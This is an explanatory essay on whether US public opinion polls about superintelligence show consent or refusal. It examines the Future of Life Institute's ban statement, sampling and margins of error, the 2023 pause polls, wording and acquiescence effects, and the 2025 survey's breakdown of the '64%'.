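# Public opinion polls as evidence of consent or refusal on superintelligence

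## What a poll measures and what consent requires

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best human performance at nearly all mental tasks. Several large companies intend to build it. Since 2023 pollsters, mostly in the United States, have asked the public about it, and majorities have said that development should slow down, or stop until someone shows that it is safe. Campaigners and some legislators cite those majorities as proof that the public has refused the risk. Critics doubt that survey answers can prove this. The disagreement is partly about survey methods and partly about what it takes for a population to consent to or refuse anything.

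The best-known text in the dispute is the *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". An Associated Press story, *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025), and Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) both covered the launch on 22 October 2025. The date now on the institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), is 27 March 2026, which therefore cannot be the launch date.

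The signatories are a deliberately odd mixture. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computer science's top prize for work that underlies current AI; Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; the right-wing commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck; Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice; and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. More than 700 scientists and public figures had signed at the launch, according to the Daily Sabah's *Prince Harry, Meghan join hundreds urging AI superintelligence ban*. The Statement's page has since shown 71,390 signatures. But a petition counts only the people who agree with it, so even a very long list doesn't show what share of the public agrees.

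The institute published a poll of 2,000 US adults with the Statement. In the press release, its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, complained that no AI developer had asked humanity whether any of this was OK. "We did – and they think it's unacceptable," he said. Its president, Max Tegmark, said 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. The news site Transformer, which disclosed that its publisher receives money from the institute, also considered the poll and the signatures together. Its article *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* contrasted the public's view with that of the White House, whose science adviser had recently dismissed talk of existential risk.

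Most of the argument that followed was about the first condition. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), who signed the Statement, collects the exchanges. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who had worked in the Trump White House, objected that any detailed version of the prohibition would be unpleasant to sign, because enforcing it would seem to require a global body with almost no check on its power. Tegmark answered that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the Statement, described the prohibition as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban "in the usual sense".

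Public buy-in got much less attention. One reader, commenting under Mowshowitz's post, asked whether any technology from fire to cellphones had ever had it. The drafters left open whether a poll, a referendum or an act of a legislature would count as buy-in, and in which countries it would be needed. This matters because, if a poll can show that buy-in is missing, a later poll could presumably show that it has arrived. Few of the signatories would probably accept 51% in an online survey as permission to build.

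### How a poll works

A poll estimates what a large group thinks by questioning a small part of it. For a random sample, the pollster starts from a list that covers almost everyone, such as all the residential addresses in the country, and invites people from it at random. AAPOR (2022), the American pollsters' professional association, notes that random sampling was the gold standard for decades. Many pollsters now use it to recruit a standing panel by post, whose members then answer questionnaires online. An opt-in panel also works online and is far cheaper, but its members volunteer, either through an advertisement or through a website that rewards people for taking surveys. The pollster then fills quotas by age, sex, race and so on from those who signed up.

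Some people answer surveys more readily than others, so neither kind of sample is fully representative of the country. Pollsters correct for this by weighting. Suppose that college graduates make up 50% of a sample but only 35% of the population. The pollster counts each graduate as 0.7 of a person (35/50) and each non-graduate as 1.3 (65/50), so that the sample matches the population on education. The sample may still differ from the population in other ways, so careful pollsters weight on many characteristics at once. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, typically uses 12. Weighting cannot fix a difference between the people in a group who answer surveys and those who don't. If the non-graduates who take surveys are more worried about AI than those who ignore them, counting each non-graduate in the sample as 1.3 people does not remove the error.

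Pollsters often release results as toplines, a document that lists each question with the percentage of the whole sample that chose each answer. Toplines are worth finding because a press release may quote a percentage without the question. They also include a note on method. According to the note in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), 1,004 likely voters answered the February 2026 poll through web panels within two days. The pollsters weighted respondents by gender, race, education, birth year, vote in the 2024 presidential election, and whether they had passed attention checks, which catch people who click through without reading. The note gives a margin of error of 4.7 points.

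### The margin of error

For a simple random sample, in which everyone has the same chance of selection, the margin of error comes from a short formula:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here *p* is the share of people who give a certain answer and *n* is the number of people in the sample. The square root is the typical difference, due to chance, between a sample's share and the population's share. A range extending 1.96 times that difference on either side of the sample's share would contain the population's share in about 95 of every 100 samples. Since p(1 − p) is largest when *p* is one half, pollsters usually quote the margin for a 50% result.

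A poll of 2,000 respondents has a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 2,000), or about 2.2 percentage points, at 95% confidence. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the survey that the institute published with the Statement, gives the same figure. Because the margin depends on the square root of the sample size, halving it takes four times as many respondents. Subgroups have larger margins than the full sample, so a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of 3.1 points overall but 6.9 points for the 200 Hispanic respondents in it.

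Weighting widens the margin of error because some people's answers count for more than others'. Pollsters account for this by multiplying the margin by the square root of a number called the design effect. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025), at Elon University, surveyed 500 users of AI chatbots and similar tools. The formula alone gives a margin of 4.4 points, but the design effect was 1.37, whose square root is about 1.17, so the center reported 5.1. For the February 2026 poll of 1,004 voters, the formula gives 3.1 points and the toplines list 4.7. If weighting explains the whole gap, the design effect was about 2.3, and the poll was about as precise as a simple random sample of 435 people.

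These calculations depend on random selection. In an opt-in poll, nobody knows each person's chance of being included, so the margin of error does not apply, according to AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023). Pollsters can still compute a range that looks the same, but Pew Research Center's *Variability of survey estimates* (2018) explains that this range depends on assumptions about what other samples of the same kind would have looked like.

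Even for a random sample, the margin of error covers only chance variation in who is selected. It leaves out error from people who could not have been selected, people who ignored the invitation, and people who misunderstood the question or misreported their opinion. Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024) cites several studies in which the average total error was closer to twice what the stated margin implies.

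Mercer and Lau (2023), in *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, measured that total error directly for Pew. They gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 US adults in six samples of about 5,000, three from random-sample panels and three from opt-in sources, and checked the answers against official figures on 28 matters such as voting, health and work. The formula gives 1.4 points for a sample of 5,000, but the random-sample panels missed by 2.6 points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Much of the opt-in error seems to have come from people who said yes to almost anything. In the opt-in samples, 8% of adults answered yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, against 1% to 2% in the random-sample panels, and the share of adults receiving food stamps was overstated by 16 points. A habit like that would inflate support for whatever the question proposed, whether banning superintelligence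 or building it.

Mercer and Lau could run this check because government agencies count votes and food-stamp recipients. There is no register of people who want superintelligence banned, so nobody can run the same check on polls about a ban.

Still, errors of this size are too small to overturn some of the majorities in question. If a poll finds 64% support and is off by six points, true support is still at least 58%. Polls struggle to call close elections, where two points can decide the result, but they are good at showing roughly where people stand on an issue, as Pew Research Center's *Tips for journalists covering polls during election season and beyond* (2024) points out. If the polls on superintelligence are misleading, random sampling error is unlikely to be the main reason.

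### Preference, consent, refusal and authority

People cite these polls to support at least four different conclusions. The most modest is that the public has a preference, for example that most people would rather development slowed down. A preference is a state of mind that someone can have without telling anybody, and having it does not permit or forbid anything.

Consent is an act by which a person permits others to do something to them that would otherwise wrong them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes it as one person agreeing to another's doing a particular thing to them, under a particular description of it. In medicine, the agreement counts only if the patient has enough information, agrees freely and is capable of deciding. Philosophers disagree about why these conditions matter, and about whether the right state of mind could be enough for consent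 without any outward sign.

Wanting something is different from consenting to it. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) describes Holt, who has never wanted children but agrees to have one because a partner and the surrounding society make childlessness so difficult. More commonly, people want something they have not consented to, as when a patient badly wants an operation but has not yet signed the form. Similarly, someone who tells a pollster that they favour rapid AI development has expressed a wish but has not authorised any company to do anything, and nobody told them that their answer would count as authorisation.

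Refusal is an expressed no, which differs from the mere absence of consent. Suppose a man wants to park a removal van on his neighbour's drive while she is away for the weekend. If he can't reach her, he lacks her consent and should not park there, but she has not refused and may well agree once he asks. If he reaches her and she says no, he still should not park there, but doing so would now override her decision rather than proceed without one. She might also give conditional support, by agreeing that he can park there once he has padded the gatepost. Until he pads it, he has no more right to use the drive than if she had said no, but he knows what would change that.

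Aguirre's remark in the press release combines the first two situations. His statement that no developer asked humanity is a claim about missing consent. It would be true even if everyone favored superintelligence, so it needs no poll to support it. He also says that people find the project unacceptable, which is a claim about refusal and does need the poll. Tegmark's 95% figure also fails to separate them. It appears to cover everyone except the 5% who backed unregulated development, so it would include people who were unsure and had neither consented nor refused.

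The distinction matters in practice because a valid refusal can require less understanding than valid consent. If a patient refuses surgery because of a simple misunderstanding, doctors still may not operate, even though an equally confused yes would not have been valid consent. It is not obvious that the same holds for a whole population. If it does, ill-informed opposition in a poll counts for more than ill-informed support.

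In a democracy, a government's authority to act comes from a procedure that gives everyone bound by the result a fair say, such as an election followed by a vote in a legislature. It does not depend on each person's consent. Governments change traffic rules without asking every driver, even though the rules affect how many people die on the roads, and a legislature could ban superintelligence with only 40% of the public behind it. A poll showing 70% support would not by itself authorise a ban, since the 2,000 people who answered hold no office and nobody chose them to decide for the rest. Polls can still inform legislators, or discredit someone who falsely claims to speak for the public. "Strong public buy-in" could mean a widespread preference, something like collective consent, or an authorising vote, and a survey is direct evidence only of the preference.

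Critics raise four objections to polls on superintelligence. The majorities may depend on how pollsters phrased the question, and another phrasing might shrink or reverse them. Respondents may not understand what superintelligence is or what a ban on it would involve. Their opinions may also be unstable, because people who had no view before the pollster asked may have made one up on the spot and might make up a different one next year. Finally, even a sincere and settled opinion may have little political effect if hardly anyone votes based on it.

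## The 2023 polls on a pause and a ban, and how far wording moved the answers

The objection about phrasing is the easiest of the four to test, because a pollster can put the same proposal to people in different words and compare the answers. Several pollsters did this in 2023. That March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Within days pollsters were asking Americans about the idea. The developers did not pause, and halting some AI work for six months is a much milder proposal than banning superintelligence. But the pause question exists in more than half a dozen versions, so it is useful for seeing how much wording matters.

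### The six-month pause

On 3 April, the polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults from its opt-in panel about the pause. Respondents first read that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". They then said whether they would "support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Of the respondents, 69% supported it (41% strongly and 28% somewhat), 13% opposed it (4% strongly and 9% somewhat) and 18% were not sure. But they had heard from only one side, and might well have deferred to the signatories' expertise.

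YouGov tested the effect of wording in a follow-up poll of 1,000 adult citizens on 7–11 April, randomly assigning each respondent one of three versions of the question. The version that didn't mention the letter got 57% support and 22% opposition. The original wording got 61% and 19%. A version that added the critics' reply, that the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with enormous benefits, got 60% and 20%. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect.

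Respondents were randomly assigned to a version, so the comparison is sound even though the panel is not a random sample of the country. But it is imprecise. About 333 people saw each version, so the margin of error on the difference between two versions is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 333), or about 7.4 points. Mentioning the letter raised support by 4 points in this experiment, but the true effect could be anywhere from about −3 to 11 points.

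Support changed more between two polls that used the same wording. The original question got 69% support on 3 April and 61% a week later, a gap that chance would rarely produce in samples of these sizes. The polls differed in other ways, however. On 3 April, respondents had just estimated how likely AI was to become more intelligent than people. In the follow-up, they had first considered nine possible causes of human extinction, including AI. The follow-up also covered adult citizens rather than all adults, and the letter was no longer fresh news. Thinking about extinction might be expected to raise support for a pause, but if it did, something else outweighed that effect.

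Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, found less support. They polled 2,444 people for the think tank Rethink Priorities on 14 April, through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies. They wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, added a short opposing view from "other technology leaders", and allowed a neutral answer. They found that 51% supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. (They quote the follow-up results above as 58–61% support and 19–23% opposition, a point off the pollster's own account, probably because of rounding.) Elsey and Moss suggest that their more neutral framing explains the lower support. It can't fully explain it, since the version with the critics' reply also gave both sides and got 60% support. The neutral answer probably reduced support, but it should have reduced opposition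 too, and opposition was higher.

The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies attitudes to the moral standing of animals and machines, repeated the original question between May and July 2023 in its AI, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS). *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports 69.1% support on that question and 65.9% support for a "reversed version" framed from the critics' view. A reader could easily take the second figure to mean that 65.9% sided with the critics, which would imply that most people backed whichever side they had just heard from.

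The questionnaire, reproduced in an appendix to *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023), rules this out. Respondents read that critics of the letter expected "enormous social and economic benefits" from AI research, then answered the same question about supporting or opposing a pause. After this preamble, which gave only the case against a pause, 65.9% of all respondents, including the unsure, supported one, 3 points fewer than after a preamble that gave only the case for it. The test is weaker than random assignment, because the same people seem to have answered both versions and some may have repeated their answer to be consistent.

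*US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a round-up of that year's surveys by the research group AI Impacts, includes another wording. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution about AI, had asked about a "legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research", which 49% supported and 25% opposed. The table compares all of these results, and its last column excludes everyone who was neutral or unsure.

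| Poll | What respondents read | Support | Oppose | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | The letter and its fears | 69% | 13% | 84% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | The bare question | 57% | 22% | 72% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | The letter and its fears | 61% | 19% | 76% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | The letter and the critics' reply | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Elsey and Moss, 14 April | Both sides, with a neutral answer on offer | 51% | 25% | 67% |
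| Anthis and colleagues, May–July | The letter and its fears | 69.1% | – | – |
| Anthis and colleagues, May–July | The critics' view only | 65.9% | – | – |
| AI Policy Institute, 2023 | A "legally enforced" pause | 49% | 25% | 66% |

Supporters outnumber opponents by about two to one even in the least favourable version of the question. They are less clearly a majority of all adults, because support drops to about half when respondents can choose a neutral answer or when the question specifies legal force.

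### Slower, faster or the same

Adding or removing arguments moved support for a pause by a few points. Changing the answer options can have a much larger effect, as the 2023 questions on the pace of AI development show. When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between slowing AI down and developing it more quickly, 72% chose slowing down and 12% chose speeding up. In another of its questions, asked after brief arguments, 82% wanted to "go slowly and deliberately" and 8% wanted to speed up. Public First, a polling firm, also let people say that development should continue at around the same pace. In that poll, 33% wanted it slower, 39% wanted no change and 11% wanted it faster.

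AI Impacts, which collected these figures, warns that several of the organisations behind them may have agendas. But the pattern could arise without a biased sponsor. If a poll doesn't let people say they are content with the current pace, they have to pick a side, and most of them seem to pick the cautious one. The AIMS survey did offer that answer, and 48.9% called the pace too fast, 30.0% called it fine, 2.5% called it too slow and 18.6% were not sure.

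The share of Americans who wanted AI to slow down in 2023 was between a third and four fifths, depending largely on whether they could choose the status quo. In these four polls, no more than 12% wanted it to speed up. An advocate who quotes the 82% is probably counting many people who would have been happy to leave things as they were.

### What the AIMS survey asked about bans

AI Impacts summarized the 2023 surveys as showing that most people supported a pause on some AI development but not a ban on AI. The AIMS survey included an intermediate proposal, a ban only on AI that surpasses humans.

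The Sentience Institute ran its main survey in late 2021, with 1,232 US adults, and again in April and May 2023, with 1,169. The questions on smarter-than-human AI come from a one-off supplement, which 1,099 people answered between May and July 2023. The institute recruited each wave from several commercial panels, including Ipsos, Dynata and Disqo, until the sample matched the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, income and education. It dropped anyone who failed an attention check. It calls the samples nationally representative, though the panels are opt-in.

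For each statement, respondents chose one of six answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", or "no opinion". Anthis and colleagues report that 62.9% supported banning "artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans", and 64.4% supported a global ban on data centres large enough to train AI systems smarter than humans. The institute deliberately left artificial general intelligence undefined. "Smarter than humans" is also a lower threshold than superintelligence, since a system slightly smarter than an ordinary person might meet it.

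These two percentages leave out everyone who chose "no opinion", according to the notes in Pauketat and colleagues, whereas the pause percentages count all respondents. If more than about 20% of the sample had no opinion on banning smarter-than-human AI, the 62.9% who supported a ban among those with an opinion would be less than half of everyone asked. As a rough guide, 18.6% were unsure on the question about pace. If the same share had no opinion on the ban, 51% of all respondents would have supported it.

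In the same supplement, more respondents supported global bans on developing "AI-enhanced humans" (71.1%) and "robot-human hybrids" (72.3%) than supported one on smarter-than-human AI. The survey left these terms undefined too. So some of the support for banning smarter-than-human AI may reflect a general dislike of anything that sounds like science fiction.

The surrounding questions may also have affected the answers. The main survey in spring 2023 and a supplement a few weeks later both included proposals to ban hybrids, enhanced humans and sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences. Support for these bans was higher in the supplement, by 4.5, 5.3 and 8 points respectively. Anthis and colleagues note that the supplement focused more on risks to humans, though chance may also have contributed to the difference.

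### Agreeing with everything

Survey researchers use the term acquiescence for the habit of saying yes to almost anything, which Mercer and Lau noticed in opt-in samples. Some people agree out of politeness, and others because agreeing takes less effort than thinking of an objection. A question that offers "support" and "oppose" side by side, like the pause question, is less vulnerable to this. The AIMS ban questions are vulnerable because they all ask people to agree or disagree with a statement.

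The usual check is to include both a statement and its opposite, which the supplement did for regulation. In it, 71% agreed with "I support government regulation that slows down AI development", and 37% agreed with the same sentence with "oppose" in place of "support". These add up to 108%, so if the same people answered both, at least 8% agreed with both. The overlap would be larger if some people disagreed with both.

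These percentages also exclude people with no opinion. If a tenth of the sample had no opinion on each statement, and they were different people each time, the overlap could disappear. That seems unlikely, since someone with no opinion on supporting a regulation will usually have none on opposing it.

Taken at face value, the reversed statement puts support at 63%, the share who disagreed with opposing the regulation. The two results would fit together if 8% of people agreed with anything and everyone else answered consistently. Then 63% would favour the regulation and 29% would oppose it, and adding the 8% to each side gives the 71% and 37% that the survey recorded. On these assumptions, acquiescence raises measured support by 8 points, but a majority favours the regulation even without it.

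Average scores lead to the same conclusion. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyses the supplement's answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 4.90 for supporting the regulation and 3.40 for opposing it. Consistent answers to opposite statements should add up to 8, because someone who gives one statement a 6 should give its opposite a 2. These averages add up to 8.30, so respondents leaned towards agreement by about 0.15 points per statement. Subtracting this leaves average support at 4.75, still clearly above the midpoint of 4.

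The supplement had no reversed statement about bans, so nobody can repeat this calculation for the 62.9%, but there is some indirect evidence. Bullock and colleagues also asked people whether they agreed with statements such as "I trust chatbots" and "I trust robots". People who agree with everything would agree both that they trust AI and that governments should ban the most advanced kinds, which would push the correlation between the two upwards. The correlation was −0.38, meaning that those who trusted AI tended to reject the bans, so most people must have been responding to what the statements said.

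A pollster can also avoid the problem by not asking people whether they agree with a statement. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens in spring 2026 how regulated AI should be, with answers running from "much more" to "much less" and "no change" in the middle. Of these, 48% said much more and 27% said somewhat more, while 4% wanted less. The agree-or-disagree format therefore does not explain Americans' wish for more regulation, though regulation can mean much less than a ban.

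### Banning and not allowing

Acquiescence makes a ban look more popular than it is, but the word "ban" may make it look less popular. In *Experiments in Wording Questions*, Donald Rugg (1941) asked two similar samples of Americans about public speeches against democracy. Asked whether the United States should forbid such speeches, 46% of the first sample said yes and 39% said no. Asked whether it should allow them, 62% of the second sample said no and 21% said yes. Forbidding something and not allowing it are the same in practice, yet support was 16 points higher with the milder wording, and 21 points higher among people with an opinion.

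Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s and described it in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). Far fewer Americans wanted to suppress such speeches by then, but the gap remained, with roughly a quarter saying they would forbid the speeches and nearly half saying they would not allow them. The gap was smaller for more concrete subjects, such as cigarette advertising on television. In *Not Forbidding Isn't Allowing* (1986), Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz proposed that people without strong views say no to either question because both forbidding and allowing sound like taking a stand. Acquiescence can't explain the gap, because people who agree with everything would forbid the speeches in response to one question and allow them in response to the other.

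If "ban" works like "forbid", more people would say companies should not be allowed to build smarter-than-human AI than would say governments should ban it. None of the 2023 surveys described here asked both questions, so we can only guess the size of the difference. It might well be large, because smarter-than-human AI is abstract and unfamiliar, which makes it more like speeches against democracy than cigarette adverts.

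Rugg's 16 points represent people who would refuse permission if asked but would not call for a prohibition. A poll on a ban counts them as opponents of the ban, even though they would not allow what it prohibits. A question about allowing superintelligence is therefore probably a better test of whether the public has refused it than a question about banning it.

### How the pollster describes AI

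Some critics worry that describing AI in human terms gives the public a distorted picture of it. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this with 815 Americans from Prolific. They edited articles about AI into two versions. In one, for example, nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading. The version they read made little or no difference to their views on most subjects, including AI's effect on society and whether testing can make it safe.

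Of the 815 participants, 97 instead read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and their views did change. They came to see AI's effect on society as worse and became less confident in safety testing. The result on losing control of AI was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues did not ask about a pause or a ban, but their results suggest that pollsters should worry less about words that make AI sound human and more about the information in a preamble.

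Changing the kind of AI a question asks about can change the answers a great deal. The AIMS main survey asked how people should treat *sentient* robots and AIs, and the supplement asked about robots and AIs in general. Agreement was 3 to 19 points higher for sentient ones on every statement. For example, Anthis and colleagues report that 37.7% supported legal rights for sentient AIs and 26.8% for AIs in general.

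The way AI was described may also have caused the largest difference Elsey and Moss found between their results and earlier polls. In their April 2023 poll, 48% expected AI to do more good than harm and 31% expected more harm than good. When Monmouth University asked a similar question that January, 9% expected more good, 41% expected more harm, and 46% expected equal amounts of each. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people think of hostile machines. But it also offered fewer answers, which probably led more people to choose the middle one.

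Polls can differ for reasons other than wording. These two also asked, in nearly identical words, whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Monmouth found 55% in favour and 41% against, while Elsey and Moss found 70% and 21%. That 15-point difference in support is bigger than any gap between versions of the question in the April pause experiment. It must come mostly from something other than wording, such as the three months of AI news between the polls or differences in who answered them.

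### Who is on the panel

In late 2024, the Sentience Institute directly measured how the choice of survey panel affected answers. It gave the AIMS questionnaire to 1,099 people from its usual mix of panels and to 1,510 people recruited through Prolific's "Representative Sample" option. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 66% of the usual sample and 57% of the Prolific sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI. The samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions.

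Those 9 points equal the gap between the pause poll that Elsey and Moss ran on Prolific (51%) and the version with the critics' reply (60%), so the panel could account for much of the difference they attributed to neutral framing. Elsey and Moss adjusted their results for age, income, education, party and other characteristics, but such adjustments might not help. Pauketat and colleagues' Prolific sample was more liberal and less religious than their usual sample, and much more used to AI, with 64% having had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29%. Yet the background characteristics they examined explained only 7.6% of the gap between the two samples in caution about sentient AI.

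Pauketat and colleagues regard the usual sample as the better guide to public opinion because it matches the census on more characteristics. That may be right, but the usual sample was more cautious about AI and felt more threatened by it, while also showing more moral concern for AIs and being readier to believe that they have minds. This combination is odd because in the 2023 supplement, more cautious people tended to be less concerned about how AIs are treated. The usual sample might simply contain more people who agree with whatever statement they are given, an explanation the researchers did not test.

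### How many people supported a ban

Some of these corrections can be applied to the 62.9% who supported banning smarter-than-human AI. If 8% of those with an opinion would have agreed with anything, as the regulation statements imply, that leaves 55% genuinely for the ban and 37% against. If 18.6% of the whole sample also had no opinion, the same share that was unsure about the pace of AI, then about 45% of all respondents supported the ban and 30% opposed it.

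This estimate is rough because both corrections come from other questions. A different panel might lower it by several more points, although part of the difference between panels may be due to acquiescence, which the estimate already corrects for. Asking what companies should be allowed to do might raise it again, perhaps to well over half.

The supporters' lead over opponents is much harder to dismiss than their majority. Opponents would outnumber supporters among people with an opinion only if about 26% of those people would agree with any statement, three times the share that the regulation statements suggest. Supporters of a ban on smarter-than-human AI therefore probably outnumbered opponents in 2023 by about three to two, but they may not have been a majority of American adults.

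## The 2025 Future of Life Institute survey and what respondents understood

The 2023 polls mostly didn't explain what smarter-than-human AI would be. In the survey that the Future of Life Institute published with the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025, respondents read a description of the technology before giving an opinion. They also took a short test of what they knew about AI. The survey can therefore be used to check the objection that people oppose superintelligence because they don't understand it. The institute was campaigning for a prohibition when it published the survey, so both the description and the test need a careful look.

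### The description of "Superhuman AI"

Bryson Gillette, the firm that ran the survey, questioned 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, reaching them by text message and through a panel. It says it selected all of them at random but does not say what it selected them from. Texting random phone numbers would give a nearly random sample, apart from the people who ignore the text, but a random selection from an opt-in panel would still include only people who had chosen to join it. The stated margin of error of 2.2 points is therefore best read as a minimum.

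The pollsters defined Superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to the usual meaning of superintelligence. Their examples included scientific discoveries beyond human reach, new technologies, better coordination of global shipping, strategic planning that can outmanoeuvre human organisations, and AI that designs better AI. Respondents then read that companies including Meta and OpenAI intend to build Superhuman AI, and that there is controversy over whether anyone should. They also read that proponents expect "enormous benefits" and critics warn of "extreme risks".

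Most of this is fair, but the sentence about speed is the most open to challenge. Respondents read that many AI researchers believe superhuman AI could follow within months or even weeks of "Expert-level AI", meaning autonomous systems that match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. Many researchers do believe this, but many others don't, and the survey didn't mention them. Still, few respondents went on to say that expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI, so the sentence probably didn't sway many of them.

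Respondents also rated six possible benefits of superhuman AI as reasons to develop it and six risks as reasons not to. In the firm's report, these ratings come before the question about development. If the questionnaire followed the same order, respondents had just considered both risks such as human extinction and benefits such as the end of disease and scarcity when they gave their overall view.

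### What the 64% consists of

The pollsters sorted respondents into three groups. They called people "not bought in" if they wanted the technology never developed, or developed only after someone had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe, and "bought in" if they wanted it developed through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. Those in between were "ambiguous". The table combines the firm's figures with breakdowns from Transformer and the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

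| Position | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only once confirmed controllable and safe | 40% | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Bought in | 17% | 16% |
| Remainder, presumably unsure | 4% | 4% |

(The firm's executive summary puts the bought-in share for expert-level AI at just under one in ten, which does not match the 17% in its own detailed results. The 17% is more likely to be right because it fits with the other figures.)

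The 64% who did not already support superhuman AI include 30% of adults who rejected it and 34% who gave conditional support. The second group would presumably change their answer if someone met the condition. Together with the 16% who already supported it, that makes 50% of adults who would accept superhuman AI on some terms. An advocate of building it could quote that 50% as honestly as a campaigner quotes the 64%, but both figures include the 34%, and quoting either alone hides that their support is conditional.

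Hardin's press release attributes to the 64% the view that nobody should develop superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe. This describes the 34% fairly well, though the answer they chose mentioned confirmation, not scientific agreement. It understates the position of the 30%, who ruled out development even if scientists agreed. Tegmark's claim that 95% don't want a race overstates opposition. Only 5% chose "as quickly as possible", but another 11% were content with normal business processes, which is arguably how companies are developing AI already.

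However one groups the answers, respondents who opposed developing superhuman AI under present conditions outnumbered those who accepted it by four to one. In 2023, Americans probably favoured a ban on smarter-than-human AI by a much narrower margin, roughly three to two. The questions are too different to show that opinion moved, especially since the 2025 question offered a middle course between a ban and no ban, which a third of respondents chose.

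Respondents could also reject superhuman AI without expecting anyone to prevent it. In the survey, 67% thought it would be built, and 23% thought technical obstacles or governments would stop it. About half expected it within five years. Many of those who said no must therefore have believed it would be built anyway.

### Support for policies that conflict

In another part of the survey, respondents rated several approaches to AI policy one at a time. According to the Future of Life Institute, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 12% opposed it. About as many wanted AI regulated like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before release, and 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until someone proves it safe. (This is a different 64% from the one above, and the two are easy to mix up.)

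Since 73% and 64% add up to 137%, at least 37% of respondents must have supported both slow development and an immediate pause, though a government can't do both at once. These respondents weren't necessarily confused. They could say yes to both, and someone who would most like a pause might also support slow development as better than what is happening now.

Support for unrestricted development is harder to explain away. Among people who scored low on the knowledge test, 39% supported it, even though that group's most popular approach was heavily regulated development, followed by an immediate pause. Among people who said they work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavy regulation, so at least a few must have supported both. Some of this is probably acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a survey proposes, which could let a pollster report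 a majority for a pause, a regulator or unrestricted development, depending on which the sponsor preferred.

For this reason the three-way question about development, which made people choose, is better evidence than the policy ratings.

### The case that the public does not know enough

Political scientists were worrying about uninformed opinion long before anyone polled about AI. In *What Americans Know about Politics and Why It Matters* (1996), Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter collected decades of survey questions about basic political facts and found that most people got most of them wrong. Crampton writes in *Political Ignorance and Policy Preferences* that a competent vote would seem to require knowing who is in office, how the system works, what one wants, and what the main candidates want. Many voters lack some of this knowledge.

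One standard reply, from the economist Donald Wittman, is that mistakes cancel out. If uninformed people are as likely to err in one direction as the other, the informed ones decide the result. The other, from Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins, is that people with little information can take cues from those who have more. The economist Bryan Caplan rejected the first reply in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007). He argued that the public's mistakes on economic questions tend in the same direction, partly because people are too pessimistic, so the mistakes do not cancel out however many people a pollster asks.

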